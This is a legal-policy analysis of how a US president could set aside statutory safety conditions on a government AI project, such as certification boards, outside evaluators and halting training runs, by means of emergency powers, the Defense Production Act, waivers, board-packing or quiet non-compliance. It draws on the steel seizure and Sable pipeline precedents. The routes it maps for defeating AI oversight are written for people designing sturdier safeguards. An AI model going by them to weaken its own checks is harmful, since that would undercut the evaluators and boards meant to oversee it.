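# Emergency powers that could override safety conditions on a state AI project

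## What it takes to set aside a safety condition written into law

In a state AI project, a government owns, runs or directs an effort to build frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). The government might set up its own laboratory, take over a private one, or tell a private company what to build. A legislature that authorises or funds such a project can set safety conditions by statute, which the project must meet before or while it trains or uses a model. Emergency powers let the executive act faster or more freely in a war or another crisis than ordinary law allows, and a president who thinks a safety condition is causing too much delay may well use them. Here, "override" means any act by the executive to go ahead while a condition is unmet, whether or not the act is lawful.

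No US federal statute now imposes conditions of this kind on a government AI project. The nearest thing is a promise by private companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. President Donald Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories accept "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and a vague reference to future "laws or regulations" leaves room for firmer requirements. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also talked of a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools but named no members. The Accord creates no binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026)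 points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

Talk of public ownership makes a state AI project more than hypothetical. In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take direct equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) observed that this put him close to the position of the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. The administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but it had no legal mechanism for this plan, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). In an interview that TIME published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the frontier labs but said of a stake, "I might. Maybe I could do that." OpenAI had reportedly offered Washington 5% in July, while Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic,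 according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). A 5% shareholder cannot order a training run, so that stake would not make OpenAI a state AI project. But it would give the government a financial interest in fast deployment and make it easier to move later to directing the company outright.

Three invented conditions make the legal problem concrete. Suppose Congress passes a statute for a state AI project with these terms:

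- Condition A: the project deploys no model until an independent board certifies it. Deployment includes use inside the government.
- Condition B: outside evaluators, some of them foreign, have access to the project's models.
- Condition C: the board can halt a training run.

The three conditions would fail in different ways. Getting around condition A requires deploying a model, which at least the people inside the project will notice. Condition B can end with little notice when an official lets a clearance lapse or closes an account. Condition C has no effect until the board uses it, so a project could defeat it by hiding what it is training from the board. The foreign evaluators in condition B are probably the most vulnerable part, because a president can object to them on grounds of secrecy without objecting to safety testing. A milder version of that dispute has already come up. Trump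 issued Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, and its supporting framework for government review of frontier models remains unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether that framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Where a condition can sit, and who can remove it

The same words bind more or less tightly depending on the kind of document that contains them.

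| Where the condition sits | Who can undo it | What that takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constitution | Congress and the states together | Normally two-thirds of both houses, then three-quarters of the states |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president | A majority in each house and a signature, or two-thirds of each house over a veto |
| Executive order | The sitting president | A new order |
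| Contract | The parties, or the government alone if it accepts the cost | An amendment, a termination or a breach |

Amending the Constitution to regulate model testing is not realistic, so a statute is the strongest protection available in practice. It protects well against a president who acts alone, but poorly against one who has the support of Congress. Congress can remove a condition with ordinary majorities and the president's signature, but if the president opposes the condition, restoring it takes two-thirds of both houses.

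An executive order lasts as long as the sitting president wants it to. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* notes that Trump's order of January 2025 revoked several Biden-era directives. Secrecy weakens this kind of rule further, because outsiders who cannot read a requirement will not notice when an official softens it. The framework behind Executive Order 14409 is both voluntary and confidential, and the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to publish it.

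Contracts already provide some of the safety conditions on private labs. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates them before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An agreement like this may even be harder to set aside than an executive order, because breaking a contract gives the other party a legal claim. In a state AI project, however, the government may be both parties to the contract. If a private company is the other party, its usual remedy against the United States is money, which would not withdraw a model that had already been deployed.

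### Four routes to an override

When condition A is in force as a statute, the least dramatic way for a president to deploy an uncertified model is to use a waiver clause, a passage in the same statute that lets an official suspend its requirements. If Congress wrote that the president may skip certification on finding that national security demands it, the president need only sign a finding to that effect. Using the clause doesn't break the law, so any dispute will be about whether the finding was honest and whether the president followed the clause's steps.

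Without such a clause, the president's lawyers will look for another statute that overrides the condition. Congress has passed many standby powers, which take effect only when someone declares a war or an emergency. In 1939 the Attorney General listed ninety-nine of them, a count Justice Robert Jackson cited in the 1952 steel case (opinions available on FindLaw). The candidates for an AI project include the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which covers transactions with a foreign element. Congress wrote both long before anyone proposed certifying AI models. The lawyers therefore have to argue that a general power to deal with crises overrides a specific rule about deployment, and a court has to decide what Congress meant.

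A president can also claim a power that comes directly from the Constitution, usually as commander in chief, and argue that no statute can take it away. This is a much bolder argument than the displacement theory, under which Congress permitted the override in some other law, because it would let the president act regardless of what Congress wanted.

Plain non-compliance needs no legal theory. The project deploys the model, and nobody with the power to stop it does so. Justice William Douglas acknowledged this possibility in a footnote in the steel case, writing that what a president does in an extremity "may never reach a definitive constitutional decision". He gave the example of Abraham Lincoln, who suspended habeas corpus (the right to have a court review one's detention) on his own authority and obtained Congress's ratification only in 1863. In a classified AI project, few outsiders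 would know that a violation had occurred. Condition B matters here because the outside evaluators are best placed to notice that a model went into use without a certificate. A government that shut them out first could breach condition A almost unnoticed.

Replacing the board with members who will sign anything is a separate tactic. It satisfies condition A on paper, and whether it is legal depends on who may dismiss the members.

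In practice, governments mix these arguments. Harry Truman's administration did so in 1952, when it took over most of the American steel industry. Lawyers still apply the test from the resulting case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, to a president who acts without Congress or against it.

### The steel seizure case

In December 1951, during the Korean War, the US steelworkers' union gave notice that it intended to strike because it could not agree on a new contract with the steel companies. President Truman referred the dispute to the Federal Wage Stabilization Board, but the Board's report did not lead to a settlement. On 4 April 1952 the union called a nationwide strike to begin at 12:01 a.m. on 9 April. Truman believed that a stoppage would immediately endanger national defense, since almost every weapon contained steel. A few hours before the deadline he issued Executive Order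 10340, directing Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running.

Sawyer directed the presidents of the seized companies to stay on as operating managers for the United States, under his instructions. A takeover of an AI lab could easily look the same, with the existing staff working under a new chain of command. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

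The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The government argued that the president had "inherent power" to act, and that the judge should in any case refuse an injunction because the companies could seek compensation later. The district court ruled against the government on every point and ordered an end to the seizure, but the court of appeals suspended that order the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May, heard it on 12 May and ruled against the president on 2 June, by six votes to three.

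Even this extraordinarily fast litigation took about eight weeks, and the government held the mills for nearly all of that time. Truman could give the mills back, but a government that had deployed an uncertified model for eight weeks would find it much harder to reverse the effects, particularly if it had passed copies to allies or built military systems around the model.

Justice Hugo Black's short and rather absolute opinion for the Court held that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorised the seizure. Two laws did let the president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them, and called the DPA's seizure procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had also voted down a proposal to let the president seize plants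 in labour disputes. Black held that the president's constitutional command of the armed forces did not include taking private property to keep production going. He also held that a president whose duty is to execute the laws cannot make them, and that the Constitution gave the power to make law to Congress "in both good and bad times".

The DPA included an emergency procedure, but the administration skipped it because it considered the required steps too slow. This matters for anyone drafting safety conditions, because a government would very likely make the same complaint about a certification board.

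Later courts and lawyers have relied more on Jackson's opinion than on Black's, which Jackson joined but for different reasons. Jackson, who had been Franklin Roosevelt's Attorney General, thought that presidential power depends on the attitude of Congress, and he distinguished three situations in what he called a "somewhat over-simplified grouping".

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. His authority is then at its greatest, because he has his own powers plus whatever Congress can delegate. Courts will presume that he acted lawfully, and a challenger carries a heavy burden.
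2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president has only his own authority, in a "zone of twilight" where he and Congress may share power or where nobody knows how it divides. Jackson expected events to settle such cases more than legal theory.
3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is at its "lowest ebb", and a court can uphold him only by finding that Congress had no right to legislate on the matter.

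Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest of these positions. Nobody claimed that Congress had authorised it, and Congress had already legislated on the subject. Truman had used none of the procedures Congress had laid down for seizing plants that refused compulsory government orders, condemning property that the government needed, and handling strikes that threatened the wider economy.

The government's main precedent was Roosevelt's seizure of a North American Aviation plant in June 1941, which Jackson himself had overseen. Jackson considered that seizure different because the company had binding contracts to supply the government with defense items, and Congress had expressly authorised the seizure of plants that refused government orders. An AI developer with large defense contracts would look more like North American Aviation than like the steel companies, at least in its contractual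 obligations to the government.

Jackson also rejected the argument from necessity. He wrote that the framers of the Constitution knew what emergencies were and probably suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". Germany's Weimar constitution let its president suspend individual rights when public order was in danger, and successive governments used this power more than 250 times in 13 years before Hitler had the rights suspended permanently. Britain also gave its ministers sweeping powers in both world wars, but Parliament supervised the ministers and could dismiss them. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only when someone other than the executive controls them.

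The ruling is less firm than its six-to-three vote suggests. Black and Douglas rejected inherent emergency power outright, but Justice Tom Clark believed that presidents have some such power in grave emergencies, and voted against Truman because he had ignored procedures Congress had provided. Justice Harold Burton left open what a president might do in a more extreme case. The three dissenters would have let Truman hold the mills until Congress could act. In a crisis much worse than a steel strike, the case therefore offers less protection against a president who acts where Congress has been silent than against one who ignores a rule Congress has laid down, which was Clark's reason for voting against Truman.

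### Condition A under Jackson's test

Suppose Congress has enacted condition A, no other law authorises an exception, and the president orders the project to deploy a model the board has not certified. This order falls into the third category more clearly than the steel seizure did. In 1952 the justices had to infer what Congress wanted from the alternatives it had set up and an amendment it had rejected, whereas condition A flatly prohibits the deployment. The president could win only by persuading a court that Congress had no power to impose the condition.

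For a civilian use, such as a model that processes benefit claims, that argument looks close to hopeless. Military use is a harder case because Jackson was willing to give "the widest latitude of interpretation" to the president's command of the armed forces when it is turned against the outside world, and a model that helps direct a campaign abroad is closer to that than a steel mill is. But the Constitution also empowers Congress to raise armies and make rules for governing them, and Jackson thought the rule-making power might limit command itself to some unknown extent.

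If the law that contains condition A also has a waiver clause, and the president satisfies its terms, the statute authorises the override, which puts it in the first category and makes it very hard to challenge. If the president invokes the clause without satisfying its terms, the override falls into the third category. The DPA's seizure procedure counted against Truman in this way, because it provided a lawful means of taking property and he had not followed it. A waiver clause can therefore strengthen a condition as well as weaken it, provided that the steps it requires actually constrain the president.

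When a president relies on a statute that might displace the condition, the outcome depends on how a court interprets that statute. If the court reads the DPA as permitting deployment whatever the board has decided, the president has Congress's authority and is in the first category. If the court reads it more narrowly, the president is defying condition A and is in the third. Once Congress has enacted the condition, there is almost no room for the middle category, the "zone of twilight", so a dispute about a few general words in a 1950 statute could move a president from the strongest legal position to the weakest.

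The twilight zone describes the present better. No statute requires certification, so a president who deployed an untested model from a government project would not be defying any instruction from Congress. If an executive order imposed the requirement, the president could revoke it. Once conditions B and C are in a statute, they follow the same pattern as condition A, although the president's lawyers would have more arguments against foreign evaluators, since they could appeal to the president's role in foreign affairs and to the protection of secrets.

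This assumes that a case reaches a judge. The steel companies could sue because the government had taken their mills, and they had the money and motive to be in court within a day. If the government already owns the laboratory, there is no dispossessed owner to bring the case.

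## What the Defense Production Act lets a president order

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) on 8 September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War, and modelled it on the War Powers Acts, which had put American industry under government direction in the Second World War. The original statute had seven titles. Title II set out a procedure for taking property, which Truman's lawyers thought too slow in 1952. Congress repealed Title II and three others in 2009, according to the notes in the U.S. Code (2023), so a president can no longer use the DPA to seize a laboratory. Title I still lets the president decide whose orders a company fills first and where resources go. Title III lets the government pay for new industrial capacity with loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII defines terms and lets the government gather information and approve agreements between companies.

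A president does not have to declare an emergency to use any of these DPA powers. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose legal opinions bind the executive branch, concluded in 1982 that the DPA "is not an 'emergency' statute". It repeated that view in *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026). A president could therefore use the DPA against a safety condition without first making a public declaration that might alert Congress.

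### From finding to penalty

A Title I order starts with a judgement that the president can make alone. Under section 101(a), the president may give priority to contracts that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) argued that courts probably cannot review this judgement under the ordinary law on agency decisions, because Congress gave them no standard to measure it against. It relied on *Webster v. Doe* (1988), in which the Supreme Court interpreted similar wording about dismissals at the Central Intelligence Agency. Even if the OLC is right, courts can still decide whether the Act permits the kind of order the president has issued, and most of the recent litigation has been about that question.

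Presidents usually delegate the power. Executive Order 13603, which Barack Obama signed in 2012, divides it among cabinet secretaries by subject. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) contains a March order from Trump that changed the division. He changed it again in September, when the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) let the Interior Secretary use the energy powers independently of the Energy Secretary. If one secretary were reluctant to sign an order about AI, the president could give the power to another by signing a new delegation.

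Once the finding is made, an official can issue a rated order, which the supplier must accept and fill ahead of other work. Suppose a cloud company has promised most of its chips to a bank and a drug maker, and a state AI project needs them for a training run. Under a rated order, the company would have to serve the project before those customers.

A company that doesn't want the work has few grounds for refusing it. The president may require "any person he finds to be capable" of performing a contract to accept it. A company could dispute that it is capable, and might have a good case if the government wanted a kind of model the company had never built. Section 101(a) excludes employment contracts, so the government could order a lab to train a model but could not use Title I to make a particular engineer stay and do it.

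The president may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in such manner and "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate. The Act's definitions are broad enough to cover most of what an AI developer uses. Materials include components and products, which covers chips. Facilities include all types of buildings, which covers data centres. Services include any effort needed for the development, production or use of a "critical technology item", which probably covers training and running a model.

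The OLC thinks the power to "allocate" lets the president make a company produce something new, because the president can allocate services and the definition of services includes production. It also cited a Commerce Department regulation under which an allocation order can require someone "to take or refrain from taking certain actions". This power is less obvious, since "allocate" ordinarily means sharing out what already exists. A safety-minded president could use the words "upon such conditions" to give a lab scarce chips only if it tested its models, but the Act doesn't require this.

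The president must meet a stricter test before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. He must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting the market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". A plan to ration advanced chips across the economy would have to pass this test, but an order requiring one lab to deliver one model probably would not have to, because it would not control general distribution.

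Anyone who willfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A frontier lab could easily pay the fine, but prison would be a serious penalty for its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction.

### Information and voluntary agreements

Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president demand records and reports from companies, inspect their premises and issue subpoenas to administer the Act. President Joe Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their models. It does not entitle the government to keep its own project secret from a certification board.

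Under section 708, the president can approve voluntary agreements among companies after finding a possible direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programmes. Competitors that join get a defense against antitrust claims, which would otherwise discourage them from pooling resources. In June 2026 Trump delegated the power to make these agreements to the Secretary of War (Federal Register, 2026). AI labs could use such an agreement to share chips or staff with a state AI project. Joining is voluntary, and the antitrust defense would not excuse a missing safety certificate.

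### Contracts give way

DPA orders are designed to override private contracts, since putting the government's order first usually means breaking a promise to someone else. Under section 707, as codified, no one is liable for "damages or penalties" for an act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order, even if a court later declares the order invalid. If a lab has promised an outside evaluator two weeks with a model before release, and a DPA order requires delivery tomorrow, the evaluator probably cannot collect damages. Safety conditions that exist only in a private contract therefore give very little protection against a DPA order.

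Courts disagree about how far section 707 goes beyond contracts. The main precedent is *Hercules Inc. v. United States*, a case about the makers of the defoliant Agent Orange. The Federal Circuit decided it in 1994, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1996. On a narrow reading, the section protects a supplier only from claims that arise because the government made it fill some contracts before others. On a broad reading, it also protects the supplier from claims by people injured because it did what the government told it to do.

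Even on the broad reading, section 707 protects the person who complied from liability, but it does not make the order valid or the act lawful, and it does not repeal the rule that the act broke. A court could still set the order aside or issue an injunction against the company. However, the OLC argued in 2026 that "penalties" includes fines and imprisonment for contempt of court. If that is correct, a company could ignore an injunction without punishment while it was obeying a DPA order.

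### State law and the two safety cases

The OLC argued that a DPA order displaces state law under the Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law. It reasoned that Congress authorised the president to direct private companies, so a valid order has the force of federal law, and a company that cannot obey both the order and a state rule must obey the order. The OLC added that the DPA did not need to mention state law for its orders to have this effect, and that a president could name particular state laws in the order to remove any doubt.

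The closest precedents come from meatpacking. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Trump invoked the DPA to keep meat plants open. Two federal trial judges later sided with the meat processor Tyson Foods when people sued it under state law. In *Reed v. Tyson Foods* (2021), a judge in Tennessee reasoned that the DPA could not achieve its purpose if each state imposed its own policy on the plants. In *Johnson v. Tyson Foods* (2022), a judge in Texas held that the allocation power let the president require plants to stay open, and that this power displaced state tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. These rulings support the OLC's position on state law, but trial court decisions do not bind other judges. The rulings also do not let a company ignore a federal safety statute.

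The dispute over a California oil pipeline went much further. The pipeline had been idle since 2015, when it ruptured and spilled more than 120,000 gallons of crude oil. Under a 2020 consent decree, a court order that the parties to a lawsuit agree on, nobody could restart it without approval from California's State Fire Marshal. This was much like condition A, since an outside official had to approve operation first. Sable Offshore, a Texas company that later bought the pipeline and took on obligations under the decree, could not get the permissions it needed from the state.

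In December 2025 Sable's lawyers asked the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, to order the company to operate. In its opinion of 3 March 2026, the OLC accepted Sable's account of the facts but noted that it could not then verify them. On 13 March Wright issued the Department of Energy's *Pipeline Capacity Prioritization and Allocation Order* (2026), which directed Sable to start transporting oil immediately and to give that work priority. The OLC had described the option of naming the state laws that the order displaced, but Wright did not name any. Sable restarted the next day, as the Oil & Gas Journal's *Trump orders restart of California offshore oil transport* (2026) reported.

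California sued, and its amended complaint, quoted in Mealey's *California* (2026), argued that the DPA "contains no provision indicating that it displaces judicial power or state power". Three judges then took different approaches.

- In April a state judge, whose surname is Geck, ruled that the federal action did not override state oil regulations, according to the Miami Herald. Geck also adopted the narrow reading of *Hercules*, under which section 707 covers contract disputes, as the Santa Barbara Independent reported.
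- On 14 July a federal judge, Dolly Gee, dismissed Sable's suit against Santa Barbara County over permits for the pipeline. Sable had shown no contracts or orders that would have to wait behind the ones the government had prioritised, so it could not claim that the missing permits stopped it from complying. Gee did not decide whether the DPA overrides state law.
- On 19 August another federal judge, Stephen Wilson, ruled for the federal government in California's case. He held that the DPA "implicitly provides authority to preempt state law" and disagreed with *Hercules* to the extent that it rules out protection from all injury claims.

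*Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* (Goldberg, 2026) quotes Patrick Jacobi, a former Justice Department lawyer, as saying that no court had ever read the statute as broadly as Wilson did. Jacobi added that courts should not defer to the government's new interpretation because of the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*. California immediately appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Legal experts could not recall any federal appeals court deciding whether the DPA overrides state regulation of energy projects, so Wilson's ruling shows what a court may accept but does not settle the question.

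Wilson's treatment of the consent decree is the closest parallel to condition A. He kept the decree's approval requirement but transferred the Fire Marshal's role to a federal agency, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, which had already authorised the restart. This ended the state's veto, according to E&E News' *Court allows Sable Offshore to keep carrying oil*. A president could similarly leave a certification requirement in place but move the decision from the board to an agency that answers to the White House. In condition A, however, the board's role would come from a statute, and judges cannot rewrite statutes the way they can modify decrees.

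Wilson also found that Sable had broken the decree "without justification" and, according to Noozhawk, ordered it to pay California $1.45 million. If any of those violations came after the March order, he did not fully accept the OLC's view that section 707 would protect Sable from penalties under the decree. By then the oil had been flowing for more than five months, far longer than the government held the steel mills in 1952.

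### Other federal law is harder to displace

The Supremacy Clause would not help a president override condition A, because it ranks federal law above state law and condition A would also be federal law. The president's lawyers would have to show that Congress meant DPA orders to override other federal statutes. Several provisions of the Act set other rules aside, but none lets an order do that.

| Provision | Key words | What gives way |
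| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 101(a), priorities | "shall take priority over performance under any other contract or order" | Other contracts and orders |
| Section 101(c), energy supplies | "Notwithstanding any other provision of this chapter" | Other limits in the DPA itself |
| Section 303, government purchases | "without regard to the limitations of existing law" | Limits on how the government buys and sells |
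| Section 707, compliance with orders | "No person shall be held liable for damages or penalties" | Liability of those who comply |

The Title III wording applies only to the government's purchases, commitments to purchase, and sales under section 303 (50 U.S.C. § 4533), although it sounds like permission to ignore any statute. A president could use it to buy access to a model without following the usual purchasing rules. It does not cover what an agency does with the model after buying it, so condition A would still prohibit deployment. The board's defenders would have a harder argument if Congress had written the condition as a ban on buying uncertified models, because that would limit a purchase.

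Congress included words in section 303 that free the government from other laws but put no such words in section 101(a), which also counts against the president. Congress has also restricted the president's power over some subjects. Under section 104, for example, the DPA does not authorise wage or price controls unless Congress first approves them by joint resolution.

The president's lawyers would answer that "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" is about as broad as statutory language gets, and that an order under those words has the force of federal law. They might also cite section 708, where Congress wrote that, outside approved agreements, nothing in the Act gives anyone immunity under the antitrust laws. They could argue that Congress would not have needed this exception if the DPA never protected people from federal liability, so section 707 must cover penalties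 under other federal statutes. This is a respectable argument about penalties, but it gives much less support to the claim that an order cancels the underlying prohibition.

When two federal statutes seem to conflict, courts try to give effect to both. They conclude that the later one implicitly repealed the earlier one only if the two cannot be reconciled or Congress clearly intended the later one as a substitute. In a footnote to its Sable opinion, the OLC applied the same test to a Trump executive order and found that it had not displaced Obama's delegation of DPA powers. Courts also tend to prefer a later, more specific statute to an earlier, general one. Condition A would be later than the DPA of 1950 and much more specific about AI.

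In the Sable opinion, the OLC did not claim that a DPA order can displace another federal statute. The closest it came was arguing that an order could displace sanctions under a consent decree that rested partly on federal claims. It relied on section 707, the decree's own exception for events beyond a party's control, and the rule that courts must modify a decree when federal law no longer permits one of its obligations. A statute has no exception for such events unless Congress writes one, and courts have no general power to modify statutes.

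The administration's handling of federal pipeline rules supports the same conclusion. Sable had applied separately for relief from certain federal safety regulations, and its application was still open for public comment when Wright issued his order. Rigzone's *US DOE Orders Restart of Santa Ynez Oil Flows* reported that Sable no longer had to wait for that relief. But the government later issued a "special permit" that waives some of those regulations for two onshore sections of the pipeline, according to the Pacific Coast Business Times' *Environmental groups sue Trump administration over Sable's restart of oil production* (2026). If the administration had been confident that the DPA order overrode federal safety rules, it would have had little need for the permit. Environmental groups challenged the permit on 22 September.

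James Coleman, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Goldberg that even a broad reading of the DPA would let states keep their permitting powers under federal statutes such as the Clean Water Act. In his view, a DPA order does not override a requirement that Congress enacted, even when a state official administers it.

### Expiry, renewal and H.R. 7688

Most DPA powers expire on a set date unless Congress renews them. In 2018, Congress extended them by six years, to 30 September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. They lapsed in autumn 2025, and Congress then revived them for short periods. They now run until 11 December 2026, when the government's temporary funding also expires. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on 30 November that Congress had not yet extended that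 funding again and that negotiators were considering an extension into February or March. Congress could attach a further DPA extension to that funding bill.

If the powers lapse again, the president cannot issue new Title I orders, but the government can still sue or prosecute over conduct before the expiry date. Section 707 has no expiry date, so companies that obeyed earlier orders stay protected. A company might also claim protection for obeying an order issued during a lapse, because section 707 covers orders that a court later finds invalid. But a court could rule that such an order was never issued under the Act, because the power to issue it did not exist at the time.

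H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would renew the Defense Production Act until 30 September 2031. It would also allow certain uses of Title I only in response to a national emergency declared by the president, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill on 15 April by 41 votes to 0, but the Senate had no companion bill as of August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

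The Congressional Research Service described this test as applying to all of Title I, but the bill adds it only to section 101(b), which concerns control of general distribution in the civilian market. The bill also limits that control to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. So an official could still send a rated order to an AI lab without a declared emergency. Even if the test covered all of Title I, it would not be hard to meet, because the president decides when to declare a national emergency. It would not have stopped the Sable order, since Trump had declared an energy emergency in January 2025.

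Other changes in the bill could matter more to a state AI project. The bill would strike "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so the president could issue rated orders and allocations only after finding them necessary. It would raise the maximum fine to $100,000 and send all challenges to DPA actions directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. It would also stop the government from using Title III to build a stake of 15% or more in a company, though the 5% that OpenAI reportedly offered would be below that limit.

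The bill would also let agency heads "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies under Title I, but it does not specify which regulations are relevant. If Congress left the details of model certification to regulations, an agency might claim that it could waive them to buy a model faster. A certification requirement in the statute itself would be safer, because the clause does not mention statutes.

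### Conditions A to C under the DPA

The DPA mainly gives the president power over companies, so it matters most where a private contractor runs the state AI project. If the government owns the lab and employs the staff, the president can direct the staff without the DPA, and invoking the Act would not lift a prohibition Congress had placed on the government.

Suppose a contractor has a model that the board has not certified, and the Defense Department issues a rated order for immediate access. A court could give effect to both laws by reading the order as giving the Department priority for any model the project may lawfully deploy, which would leave condition A in force. The president's lawyers might argue that a DPA renewal passed after condition A prevails as the later statute, but extending an expiry date is weak evidence that Congress meant to repeal a specific safety rule.

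The contractor might comply with the order anyway, because it risks prosecution if it refuses and section 707 may protect it from penalties if it obeys, even if a court later rules the order invalid. It might also welcome the order, as Sable did, if it was tired of waiting for certification. If a statute relied on fining the contractor to enforce condition A, the condition could therefore go unenforced even while it remained legally valid.

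Condition B is easier to weaken indirectly. An order forbidding the contractor to give evaluators access would plainly contradict the statute. But an order giving nearly all the contractor's chips to military users might leave evaluators with a login and too little computing power to run their tests. The government would say it was only setting priorities, and the evaluators would have to show that "access" in condition B meant usable access. If their rights came only from a contract, section 707 would probably also defeat a claim for damages.

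For condition C, an order could require a cloud company to reserve its chips for a training run. The board could still halt the run, because the company could keep the chips available while the project left them unused. To override the board, the president would have to order the contractor to continue training. A court could not easily reconcile that order with the statute, and the president would need to rely on a broad reading of Title I, which even the OLC has not asserted against another act of Congress.

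## Two uses of the Defense Production Act on AI developers, in 2023 and 2026

Two administrations have used or threatened to use the DPA on AI developers, for nearly opposite purposes. In October 2023 Joe Biden used the Act's information-gathering power to make companies report on their most powerful models, including the results of safety tests. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, Trump's Secretary of War, threatened to use the Act's stronger powers to get Anthropic's model without two limits that the company had written into its contracts. No court ruled on the DPA in either episode. Biden's reporting rule ended when Trump revoked the order behind it. Hegseth dropped his threat within days and used a different kind of statute.

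### Biden's reporting rule

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or intended to. The order used this term for general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The companies had to report:

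- their training activities and plans, including how they protected the training process from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which anyone needs in order to run a copy) and how the company kept them safe
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it do something dangerous, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

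Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power.

Until Commerce wrote its own technical definitions, the order applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also applied to computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training, so a single chip would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10²⁶. A cluster at the threshold would have about 100,000 H100s. At its theoretical maximum, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in 12 days and the biological threshold in about 17 minutes. In practice, reaching 10²⁶ would take perhaps a month, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data.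 No publicly known model had crossed 10²⁶ when Biden signed the order, so at first the rule applied mostly to companies' plans.

The order required only disclosure. A developer whose model did badly in every test could report the results and release the model the same day. Condition A is much stricter, because it bars the project from deploying anything without a certificate.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Biden required the reports from developers and cluster owners under the information power in Title VII of the DPA. Biden did not use Title I. In another part of section 4.2, he relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to direct Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.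 Unlike the DPA, IEEPA requires a declared national emergency, and Biden relied on one that Barack Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign hacking.

Commerce had 90 days to start collecting the DPA reports, and the White House announced on 29 January 2024 that the department had done so. It began with a pilot survey of developers. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent regulation that would have required companies to report every quarter on any large training run or cluster they planned for the next six months, and then to answer its follow-up questions.

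Critics objected that Biden had used a law for keeping factories supplied in wartime to regulate software. They argued that the DPA's information power exists to help the president administer the Act, and that Biden had nothing to administer because he was not placing priority orders for AI models or rationing chips. Rozenshtein recalls that Republicans called the rule "overreach". Defenders could point to the Act's text, which also covers studies of whether American industry can support national defense. Commerce has surveyed industries on that basis for decades. If the armed forces will depend on AI models, the government has a good reason to ask who can build them, whether they behave reliably and whether a foreign state could steal the weights.

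This defense works better for some of the reports than for others. Questions about computing clusters and the security of model weights closely resemble an ordinary industrial survey. Whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon has less to do with industrial capacity. A permanent quarterly duty to report is also harder to describe as a study than a single questionnaire is. No court ruled on this defense while the order was in force.

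Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Commerce never finalized the proposed regulation. If it had, the regulation would not have lapsed automatically with the order. The department would normally have had to propose a repeal, take comments and give reasons that a court could review. That process would have delayed the repeal, but officials could have stopped enforcing the regulation immediately.

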